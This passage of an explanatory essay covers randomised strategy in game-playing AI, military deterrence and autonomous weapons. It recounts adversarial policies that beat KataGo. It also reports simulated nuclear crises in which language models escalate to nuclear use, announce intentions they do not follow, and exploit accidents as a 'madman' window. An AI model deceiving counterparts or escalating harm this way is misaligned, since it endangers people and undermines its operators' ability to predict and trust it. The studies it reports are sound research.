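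3. Subtract the average result of the current strategy, which is −0.75 here. The difference is the player's regret at not having chosen that action: +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking. Weight it by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to this situation if the player himself did everything possible to reach it. That "if" is the counterfactual part. Add the weighted regret to a running total for the action.
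4. In the next round, choose each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring negative totals.
5. Repeat many times, then average each player's strategies over all the rounds, giving more weight to rounds in which the player was likelier to reach the situation.

If R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a, with negative totals counted as zero, step 4 sets the probability of a to

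p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in that situation. If every total is zero, the program goes back to equal odds.

After the first round, the second player would bluff with every jack, because only bluffing has positive regret. But the first player's strategy changes too. As he calls more often, a bluff tends to lose 2 chips where a check would have lost 1, and the regret shifts towards checking. Once bluffs become rare, he folds more, and bluffing again does better than checking. The strategies in single rounds can keep cycling this way, but the average settles at bluffing with one jack in three, without anyone having to tell the program to bluff or randomise. In any two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the average strategies shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

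In January 2015, the Alberta group presented Cepheus, a program that used a variant of this method to play two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet. A perfect opponent could win only 0.000986 big blinds per game from Cepheus on average, or about one every thousand games. A big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.

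### Libratus, Pluribus and DeepNash

No-limit poker, where players may bet as much as they have, is too large for this direct approach. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built a program, Libratus, that first used counterfactual regret minimisation to produce a rough strategy for a simplified version of the game. During a hand, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand, using a method designed to avoid making the program easier to exploit. Between playing days, it added responses to bet sizes its opponents had used that were missing from the rough strategy. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won about 0.147 big blinds per hand.

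Their next program, Pluribus (2019), played six-player poker, where the minimax theorem does not apply and an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee any particular result. Pluribus also combined a strategy calculated in advance with search during play. Before each decision, it worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets would not reveal the one it had. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of about 0.048 big blinds per hand.

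Stratego, a board wargame, hides much more information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank is revealed only when it fights. A player wins by capturing the enemy's flag or leaving the enemy without a legal move. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 10³³ possible arrangements of a player's pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The most successful earlier methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which rules them out for Stratego.

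DeepNash, a Stratego program from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing about 5.5 billion games against itself and chose its moves without search. Its training process adjusted the rewards so that its strategies would settle near an equilibrium instead of circling it. Google DeepMind (2022) claimed that this made DeepNash "very hard for an opponent to exploit", and cited its ranking among the top three players of all time on Gravon, an online Stratego site.

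A ranking is weak evidence for that claim. Sokota and colleagues note that most players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games there in April 2022. Its opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. Sokota and colleagues, who were developing a competing program, asked DeepMind for a match between the two. DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

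### Randomness, search and skill in Stratego

Their own program, Ataraxos, faced a harder test in July 2025, when it played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more national titles than any other Dutch player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could prepare between games. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the games, stresses that he knew the program would not adapt and could therefore search for weaknesses throughout. The study appeared in *Nature*'s issue of 1 October 2026, as Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports.

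Ataraxos used the same probabilities for the whole series but drew from them anew in every game, so Niemeijer could have learned a good deal about them in 20 games without ever knowing where the flag was. One neural network gives probabilities for placing each piece, and the program draws an arrangement from them. It surrounds its flag with bombs about two-thirds of the time, for instance, and randomly decides whether to mirror the whole arrangement from left to right. A second network proposes moves, and a third estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. The program uses these estimates to play out possible continuations, then sets the probabilities for its next move and draws a move from them.

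Several comparisons help separate the effects of the draw, the search and the trained networks' skill. The move network alone has a rating of 2095 on the Elo scale, also used in chess, and the full program with search has 2218. By the usual formula, a 123-point gap means the stronger version should score about 67% against the weaker one. Search therefore helps, but the network already provides most of the strength. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, the network without search won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3 against Niemeijer. With search, Ataraxos then beat him 31 to 14 with 5 draws, even though he had already had 50 games to study its arrangements.

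Randomness matters most during training. The developers penalise the networks for departing too far from random choice and relax the penalty as training goes on. When they relaxed it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then its entropy (the randomness of its choices) collapsed, it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit. A program that stops trying other moves too early doesn't discover how an opponent could punish its habits, so this result doesn't separate the benefit of exploring during training from the benefit of hiding intentions during play.

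However, another version of the program, which chose its arrangements at random from all the possibilities with equal probability instead of learning them, was much weaker. This method gives the highest possible entropy, but most of the arrangements it produces are bad. The move network also guessed poorly at its opponents' pieces, because it had practised only against such arrangements.

The pull towards random moves also operates during the final search. Without it, the rating fell from 2218 to 2174, but the margins of error overlap, so the true effect might be close to zero. The search is also normally limited in how far it can move from the probabilities the move network gives. When the developers removed this limit, the rating dropped much further, to 1733, well below that of the network without any search, because the search had started to choose moves that worked only against an opponent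 with the same quirks as the network.

Strong play in Stratego requires a lot of randomness, as Sokota and colleagues say, but these comparisons suggest that randomness helps only in the proportions a skilled player would choose. Ratings can also understate differences in skill, because randomised play gives the weaker side more chances to win. A direct test of drawing arrangements at random would compare Ataraxos with a version that used its most likely arrangement in every game, against an opponent who was not told this. That version might win its first few games just as easily, but it should do increasingly worse as the opponent learned where the flag was.

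*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a newer program that uses a simpler method. It plays an online strategy game in which fog hides most of the map and both players move at the same time. A single network trained from scratch by playing itself for seven days on four graphics processors. It then beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The training rewards entropy, mainly to stop the network from settling too early on a narrow style.

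Players of Generals.io can see each other's total land and army size but little else, so they can threaten one side of the map and send the real attack through the fog on the other. Such a feint can work even if the player doesn't choose it at random, provided the opponent hasn't seen it before. The match scores measure how strong the program is, but they can't establish whether its opponents lost because they couldn't predict it. Even the better of the two humans' records, 18 wins in 50 games, might reflect ordinary luck in who gets the better map.

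### Surprise that comes from skill

A skilled player can be hard to predict even without choosing moves at random. A club player, for example, cannot foresee a chess program's moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that an author cannot realistically write a character much cleverer than himself. As observers come to think a player is more skilled, they become less confident about the player's next move but more confident that the player will win.

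An observer of an equilibrium poker player may understand the strategy completely, know the odds of every action and still be unable to say whether a particular bet is a bluff. If an enemy obtains a copy of a program whose moves involve no chance, he can run it on the same position and see what the original will do. Surprise that comes from skill alone therefore lasts only until the opponent has the same skill or the same software. If the program randomises properly, the copy reveals only the odds, as long as the random draw stays secret.

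In chess or Go, where both players see the whole board, perfect play doesn't require surprise. A perfect player could publish his complete plan and lose nothing, because some pure strategy (one without randomness) already guarantees the best result he can force. Surprise in such games is mostly a by-product of playing better than the observer. But Go programs don't play perfectly, and their mistakes may be in positions nobody has examined.

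### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an attacking program by playing it against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position, but could not read the network's internal numbers. It started from random play and faced progressively stronger versions of KataGo.

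The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. The researchers blocked this method by preventing KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and then trained another attacker.

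The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. Against the patched KataGo, it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of games against the unpatched version examining ten million positions per move. The attack also worked against other Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer.

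The attackers were poor Go players, and amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game could beat them. An observer who knew that KataGo was far stronger than its opponent would therefore have predicted the wrong winner. Under Vingean uncertainty, an observer can be confident of the result only if skill carries over from one opponent to the next, and it may not carry over against an enemy who trains specifically to beat one system.

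KataGo's developers responded by adding the ring positions to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from positions based on the attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence by training new attackers and found that KataGo was still vulnerable. One attacker beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, using a different trick in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. This attack became less effective than the ring attack when KataGo searched more deeply, so the defence, together with more search, may have made the program harder to beat.

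More randomness would probably not have prevented KataGo's losses. The program misjudged a whole class of positions, and choosing at random among moves that all rest on the same misjudgement would still lose. Predictability did make the weakness easier to find, since the attackers could practise against an unchanging copy for as long as they liked.

The KataGo results also show why a win rate is a poor measure of exploitability, which depends on how a program does against the opponent best able to beat it, not on its average result against the opponents it has faced. Self-play should in theory make a program hard to exploit as well as strong, because an idealised version of it converges to an equilibrium, but Wang and colleagues conclude that even the best real systems remain far from that ideal. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found a similar discrepancy in *Legends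 of Code and Magic*, a game in which players fight with cards they draw. Programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The experimenters trained only one such opponent per program, so another run might produce a different gap.

### Language models and rock-paper-scissors

Game programs are penalised in training for becoming too predictable, but most other AI systems are not. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, can randomise when asked to. They compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The base version had been trained only to continue text, while the aligned versions had been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

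When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all the aligned versions favoured 7, and Meta's own aligned model chose it most of the time. The base models also favoured 7, but much less strongly. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the aligned models usually avoided repeating any. Ten random draws from eleven numbers typically contain about three repeats, although a sequence with no repeats looks random to many people.

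The models then played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. Their opponent was a simple program that could read the model's probabilities for its next move and always chose the reply most likely to win. In the other game, hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the opponent searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. The number before B is the model's size in billions of adjustable parameters.

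| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, trained on example answers | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, trained on preferences between answers | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full training | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
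| Meta's aligned model | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

Tulu is a set of training methods that other researchers applied to the same base model. The base models did best in every column, but even their play was far from perfectly random. Aligned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. Larger models were not reliably better. Meta's aligned model did worse at both games with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

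The opponent in these games read the model's probabilities directly, which few real enemies could do. An enemy who saw only the moves would need time to learn the probabilities, though not much if the model nearly always answered "7". The models date from 2024, and the results may not hold for later models or for those trained differently. A language model could also easily use an ordinary random-number generator to make the draw, but it would still have to choose the right odds and recognise when to draw at random. West and Potts suggest that the failure to randomise may even be good for safety, since mixed strategies are most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

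### What does not carry over to war

Ataraxos played 163 million practice games in a simulator that applies the rules of Stratego exactly. Sokota and colleagues list military conflict among the real settings with hidden information, but limit their claim of practical use to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". A simulator of war would have to include the behaviour of weapons, weather and people, which its makers only partly understand. The odds a program learns there can therefore be bad ones to use in a real war, even if they are excellent for the simulated one.

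A program can still play well when the rules differ slightly from those it trained under. Ataraxos trained under a rule that declared a draw after 100 moves without a battle, but played Niemeijer under a limit of 200. Its developers found that this worked better than training with the limit of 200. However, the developers knew both rules in advance, and the pieces stayed the same. Ataraxos assigns every hidden piece to one of twelve known types. An enemy in war can introduce a new type of unit, or attack the sensors a program uses to locate units.

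The payoffs in war also differ from those in games. A Stratego program receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and its opponent receives the opposite. A commander may care about his aircraft, the people living near the target and the chance of a ceasefire, and his enemy may want to avoid some of the same outcomes. The contest is then not zero-sum, so the guarantees of equilibrium play in poker do not apply.

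Even decisions based on correct odds give good results only on average. A poker program can lose a large pot to an unlucky bluff and recover over the next thousand hands, but a commander with one irreplaceable ship can't make up for losing it. He may reasonably prefer a plan with a slightly worse average result and a less disastrous worst case. He can include that preference in the payoffs, but he then has to decide how much worse losing the ship would be than an ordinary setback.

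The finding about exploitable mistakes probably carries over to weapons better than the match victories. KataGo had exact rules and an enormous amount of practice, and it still had weaknesses that a poor player could exploit. A weapon trained on fewer and less realistic examples is likely to have more weaknesses, but they may be harder to find. KataGo's attackers could play as many games as they wanted against a perfect copy, while an enemy who hasn't captured the weapon has to experiment in real engagements, where he may lose the target he is trying to protect if an attempt fails.

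## When unpredictability between states does harm

Two governments in a crisis may want the same island, but both usually want to avoid a war over it, so their contest isn't zero-sum. That weakens the premise that unpredictability brings advantage, because a move the enemy didn't foresee may either win the island or start the war.

*Randomization of threats and promises* (Schelling, 1959) describes randomising in a zero-sum game as a way to keep the adversary guessing. But a threat can only work if the adversary knows about it. A government that threatens to respond to an attack wants its enemy to predict that response correctly.

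### A threat that leaves something to chance

Some threats are too large to believe. A government that promises nuclear war over a small island would ruin itself by keeping its word, so a challenger may ignore the threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called his solution "the threat that leaves something to chance". The defender threatens to create a situation that could get out of hand, rather than to start a war deliberately. For instance, it might send armed patrols into waters where the challenger's ships are sailing. A collision or a nervous gunner might then set off fighting that neither government ordered.

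The numbers here are invented to illustrate the logic. The island is worth 10 to the challenger, which would lose 200 in a war, and 15 to the defender, which would lose 150. If both sides' forces stay near the island, war breaks out with probability r before one of them leaves. To get the island, the challenger will accept an average loss of 200r only if that is less than 10, so it will run a risk of up to 5%. The defender will accept an average loss of 150r only if that is less than 15, so it will run a risk of up to 10%.

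| Risk of war | Challenger's average loss (prize 10) | Defender's average loss (stake 15) | Result if both know the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 3 | The challenger comes anyway |
| 7% | 14 | 10.5 | The challenger stays away |
| 20% | 40 | 30 | The challenger doesn't believe the defender would send patrols |
| 100% | 200 | 150 | The same, even more clearly |

The threat works when the risk is between 5% and 10%, because the defender is willing to stay near the island at that risk and the challenger isn't. Such a range does not always exist. If the island were worth 25 to the challenger, the challenger would accept a risk of up to 12.5%, and no risk the defender would accept could keep it away.

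The defender of the island, unlike the owner of the drone with two routes, has nothing to hide and wants the challenger to know the odds. If the unlucky outcome occurs, both sides lose.

### When the owner misjudges the risk

Suppose the patrols are uncrewed boats with autonomous weapons, and the defender's engineers estimate the risk of war at 7%. The challenger decides whether to stay away based on the risk it believes in, but the real risk determines how often war breaks out. If the real risk is 2% and the challenger knows it, the boats won't deter it. If the real risk is 20%, the defender is accepting an average loss of 30 to protect something worth 15, and would keep the boats at home if it knew. The worst case is that the real risk is 20% but the challenger believes it is 2%, because the challenger then sails into a danger that neither government would knowingly have accepted.

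Uncertainty about the risk does less harm than a wrong estimate. A defender that considers 4% and 10% equally likely can use the average of 7%, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the risk. But the engineers can get the average badly wrong, since it depends on how their boats behave near enemy boats they have never tested against. A risk that is acceptable once also accumulates when it is repeated. If each week of a standoff carries a 7% risk of war, the chance of war within ten weeks is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

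To deter, the danger must also depend on what the challenger does. A weapon that behaves erratically whatever the enemy does makes war more likely without giving the enemy more reason to hold back. If the boats sometimes attack ships that keep their distance, the challenger might face a 4% risk of war even when it leaves the island alone, and a 7% risk when it pushes for the island. Pushing then adds only three percentage points of risk, or an average loss of 6, which is less than the prize of 10, so the challenger pushes. The same 7% risk would have kept it away if staying out had been safe.

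### The madman theory

A leader can be unpredictable too. According to the "madman theory", a leader who seems mad can credibly make threats that nobody would believe from a sane one, such as a threat to start a nuclear war. *Madman or Mad Genius*, a study by Joshua Schwartz, attributes the theory to Schelling and the strategist Daniel Ellsberg, and says that Presidents Richard Nixon and Donald Trump embraced it.

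*Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) distinguishes "mad" leaders who seem to calculate rationally but want extreme things from those who seem not to weigh consequences at all. In the island example, a leader who valued the island at 200 would choose certain war, with losses of 150, over giving it up. His enemies might call him mad, but they would believe his threat because they could predict him very well. A leader who ignores consequences is unpredictable, but he might attack even after his enemy has given way.

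*Crazy Like a Fox?*, a separate study by Roseanne McManus, was the first to test the theory statistically on a large number of cases. She used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness, then compared how often others challenged them and how they fared in crises. A reputation for madness harmed general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges before a crisis begins. It sometimes did harm during crises too, though it may have helped under certain conditions. McManus later found that she had miscoded one side's share of military capabilities, a variable in all the main regressions, but she reported in a correction that most of the changes did not affect her conclusions.

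McManus attributes the harm to a commitment problem. According to the abstract of a talk with the same main title at CEIBS, a business school in China, perceived madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less so, especially if the reputation for madness is very strong. An adversary gains little by conceding to someone who may attack anyway, just as the challenger gained little by avoiding the erratic boats. However, the evidence is observational, and journalists may call a leader mad because he keeps getting into conflicts.

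Experiments avoid that problem, and Schwartz's five survey experiments are more favorable to the theory. They found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but also significant disadvantages at home that may cancel out those gains. People answering a survey risk nothing, though, so their answers are a rough guide to what a government would do in a crisis.

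An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory*, credits the madman approach with producing the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada in Trump's first term. But one negotiation doesn't show what a more conventional president would have obtained, and a trade dispute between friendly neighbours carries no risk of war.

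### Strategically predictable, operationally unpredictable

The US Department of Defense's *Summary of the National Defense Strategy* (2018) called for the country to be "strategically predictable, but operationally unpredictable", keeping the benefits of surprise without casting doubt on its intentions. American strength and joint action with allies would show that the United States was committed to deterring aggression, while the way it moved, stationed and used its forces would make planning harder for adversaries.

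The formula separates two questions that an enemy might ask. Washington wants the enemy to predict correctly whether the United States would fight for its ally, because a wrong answer could lead to a war that both sides would regret. But it would rather keep the enemy guessing about where an American aircraft carrier will be in March, because the enemy could use that information to plan an attack.

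The military put the second half of the formula into effect through what it calls dynamic force employment. The Strategy Bridge's *Dynamic Force Employment* quotes General Joseph Dunford, then the country's most senior officer, who told Congress in April 2018 that the approach would let the military develop a wide range of options and deploy forces quickly as needs arose. Previously, the military sent forces abroad on regular rotations, which an adversary could learn, like the old checkpoint routine at Los Angeles airport.

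Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are the clearest example of combining a predictable response with an unpredictable location. An enemy can be nearly certain that they would be used to retaliate against a nuclear attack, but it doesn't know where they are, so it can't plan to destroy them first. Hiding them discourages a surprise attack without threatening states that don't launch one.

Other forces are harder to divide in this way. If a carrier appears unannounced off a rival's coast, the rival has to decide whether this is an unusual deployment or the start of an attack. The operational surprise then creates the strategic doubt that the formula was meant to avoid. The same strategy promised broad investment in autonomy and artificial intelligence for military advantage, but its passage on autonomous systems doesn't specify which half of the formula applies to them.

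### When both sides' machines react to each other

With autonomous weapons, a crisis could also escalate before anyone has decided anything, as the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). If two hostile swarms operate close together, each has only seconds to react to signs of an attack. One swarm's software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and fire. The other swarm would then detect a real attack and respond. Neither side can test this interaction beforehand, because neither will share its software with the other.

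Altmann and Sauer compare the danger of unpredictable interactions between two states' swarms to a stock market "flash crash," in which trading programs react to one another's sales and drive prices down within minutes. Exchanges can suspend trading when that happens, but no third party can suspend a fight between two swarms.

A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why rare errors matter. Suppose 100 pairs of opposing boats shadow one another, and each boat's software wrongly detects an attack once in 10,000 hours. In one day the 200 boats accumulate 4,800 hours, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999⁴⁸⁰⁰, or about 38%, even though each boat would look very reliable in tests. If a person had to approve each shot and caught nine false alarms out of ten, the daily chance of a mistaken shot would be about 5%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent.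 If every boat on one side runs the same software, one trick of the light could cause false alarms on many of them at once.

Speed can also make deliberate attacks more likely. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argues in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that a government may fear losing very quickly to an opponent whose weapons act at machine speed, which gives it a reason to strike first or to hand more decisions to its own machines. Schelling examined an older form of this worry in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), asking whether a small initial chance of attack could grow because each side fears what the other fears. A government that thinks its rival might strike has some reason to strike first. Its rival knows this and has more reason to worry, which the first government also knows. A weapon that the enemy can't predict increases the initial fear that starts this cycle.

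Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND report in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame. They expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. For example, a captain who sees an enemy ship slow down and turn away may guess that its crew wants to de-escalate, but software trained to recognise attacks may have no category for that behaviour.

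The players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This amounts to Schelling's threat, in which a player gives up some control over his weapons, making an accident more likely, to show the enemy that he will accept the risk. But a software setting is a poor signal because the enemy can't see it. Two boats may differ only in whether someone has to approve each shot, and a government could claim either setting. A ship's crew is easier to observe, which may be one reason the researchers concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

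Wong and colleagues rightly call their report exploratory. One wargame can reveal a way a crisis could escalate that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how often real crises would escalate that way. The players also knew that nobody would die, and people had to imagine how the machines would behave.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models let researchers repeat a simulated crisis many times with actual machines making the choices. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models, all now long out of date. In each run, a single model governed all eight invented countries for two simulated weeks. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

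Later work showed that the experimental set-up strongly affects the results. A comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, published the same year, found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the scenario was worded. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to a similar wargame substantially reduced escalation. This is encouraging for users who want restraint, but it also means that a small change in the instructions can make a model's advice more aggressive.

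In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation. Three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action and announced an intention. They then acted simultaneously, and their actions could differ from their announcements. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

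Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a model chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attack occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing very severe but lesser actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to its pre-crisis position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

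Gemini came closest to following the madman strategy. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with 72 to 75% for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and it wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". It won 4 of its 12 games against the other models, while GPT-5.2 won 6 and Claude won 8. This counts slightly against the madman theory, but Gemini may just have been the weakest player. Payne's instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model that described itself that way was partly repeating its instructions.

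Predictability didn't guarantee peace either. When Claude played itself, both sides found each other highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear options on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. With one game per pairing, the difference could be chance, but it makes sense that an opponent certain to be aggressive would be no safer than one with unclear intentions.

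Payne also concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. Opponents stepped down after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. The figure for actual use of nuclear weapons was lower, at 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents stepped down when nobody had threatened them. The design also makes threats less effective, because a warning can't change what the opponent does that turn. According to the appendix on the models' decisions, each side sees the other's latest announcement only after both have acted.

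The scoring is a bigger problem. In each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. Combat wears down both sides' forces, but a player who destroys the enemy's cities can still win. Payne writes that one side's gain is the other's loss. In the terms of the island example, the game includes the prize of 10 but almost none of the loss of 200 from a war. GPT-5.2 justified one nuclear strike by saying that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)". Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation, including one that told the models that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". Because the players had almost no shared interest in avoiding war, the simulation provides little evidence of how strongly such an interest would restrain them.

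Payne's games offer some evidence about how well an owner can predict a model. In games without a fixed deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons (17% of games) and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have expected a cautious adviser. Its opponents made the same mistake. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down just before GPT-5.2 struck. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. He adds that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer versions would soon replace these models. The contrast is still large enough to show that restraint in one setting is weak evidence of restraint in another.

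Payne chose the probabilities of accidents in the games, so the games can't show how common accidents are, but they do show how the models interpreted them. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that the opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and called this a "madman" window. Neither side can easily correct a misunderstanding if one of them hopes to benefit from it.

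### Can autonomous systems strengthen deterrence?

Some researchers think automation can strengthen deterrence, and not all of their arguments depend on unpredictability. Payne cites *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), whose survey experiments suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system backs it. A machine would carry out its instructions after an attack, when a human leader might lose his nerve. This is an argument for predictability. An automatic response deters because the enemy is sure that an attack will trigger it and that nothing else will. If he suspects that the system could go off by mistake, he has a reason to destroy it first.

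Uncrewed systems may give governments more room to step back after a first clash. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would have been under much more pressure to retaliate if the aircraft had carried a crew. But attackers may also be more willing to fire first at an uncrewed system, because they expect a milder response.

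A 2018 RAND paper on artificial intelligence and nuclear war warned that deterrence depends on the capabilities a rival thinks a system has, whether or not they exist. It also considered a better outcome, as quoted by Gizmodo, in which nuclear powers find a stable arrangement that takes account of the new technology, and machines "reduce distrust and alleviate international tensions". The researchers thought it impossible to predict which outcome was more likely. The better one requires rivals to understand each other's systems fairly well, so it offers little support for weapons designed to be opaque.

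The most direct defence of uncertainty is an article in War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College. It argues that the United States could use Schelling's threat to deter China from attacking Taiwan, since a "carefully managed" element of chance might be more convincing if a promise to fight a major war no longer sounds credible. The island example supports this argument, provided that Washington can keep the risk high enough to deter China but low enough to accept, and can remove it when China holds back. Commanders have long experience of how dangerous close encounters between crewed ships are, and they can order the ships to withdraw. They would have to guess the risk with autonomous weapons that have never met their Chinese counterparts, and might be unable to recall them if the radio link failed.

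## Surprising the enemy without surprising one's own side

An owner can predict actions that the enemy cannot, although the case for a trade-off assumes otherwise. For example, a commander who draws a convoy's route by lot the evening before knows the route in advance but can keep it secret from the enemy. Owners can use computers to do the same for thousands of flights, because computers usually produce random numbers by a method that anyone with the right starting number can repeat.

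### One seed, two observers

A pseudo-random generator is a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Suppose the drone with two routes takes the next number between 0 and 1 from the generator each night, and flies A if it is below 4/11 and B otherwise. Its owner can run the generator with the same seed at headquarters and print the route for every night of the coming year.

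An enemy who knows the odds but not the seed faces about 0.95 bits of uncertainty each night, or 9.5 bits over ten nights. The owner faces none:

H(route) ≈ 0.95 bits, H(route | seed) = 0

The vertical bar means "given knowledge of". The drone keeps its guaranteed 58% chance of getting through, and its owner knows every route in advance.

The seed determines only the random part of the drone's behaviour, and the flight still depends on what the drone encounters. But an owner who knows the seed can predict a drone that randomises as accurately as one that doesn't.

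A shared seed also lets several machines coordinate without radio. In the fictional war over Isthia, the coalition's ground and naval commanders had to act on the same random draw. If both have the seed, each can calculate the draw separately, even when communications are jammed.

The seed helps after an accident too. If investigators have the seed, the exact software version and a record of what the sensors detected, they can rerun the flight and see why the drone turned left. If the drone drew its numbers from electrical noise and kept no record, they may never learn whether a fault or an unlucky random number sent it the wrong way.

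### How the secret gets out

An enemy who captures a drone with the seed in its memory can generate the same list of routes as its owner. The unencrypted module from Zaporizhzhia shows that armies do not always protect the data on their drones. A simple precaution is to load each drone with only the route for its own flight and keep the seed at headquarters. A captured drone then reveals only the route it flew, which the enemy has already seen.

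The enemy may also guess the seed. Some programs take it from the clock, and a day has only 86,400 seconds. An enemy who knows the program and the day on which the owner set it up can try every second and discard each seed that would have produced different routes from those he observed. A wrong seed matches the observed route on a given night with probability (4/11)² + (7/11)², or about 0.54. After 26 nights, the expected number of wrong seeds remaining is 86,400 × 0.537²⁶, which is less than 0.01. A seed of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try.

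Even with a good seed, a poor generator can be predicted. Many common generators are meant for scientific simulations, where nobody is trying to guess the next number. Anyone who sees 624 outputs in a row from one of these, the Mersenne Twister, can calculate all the rest. Cryptographers design other generators to prevent this.

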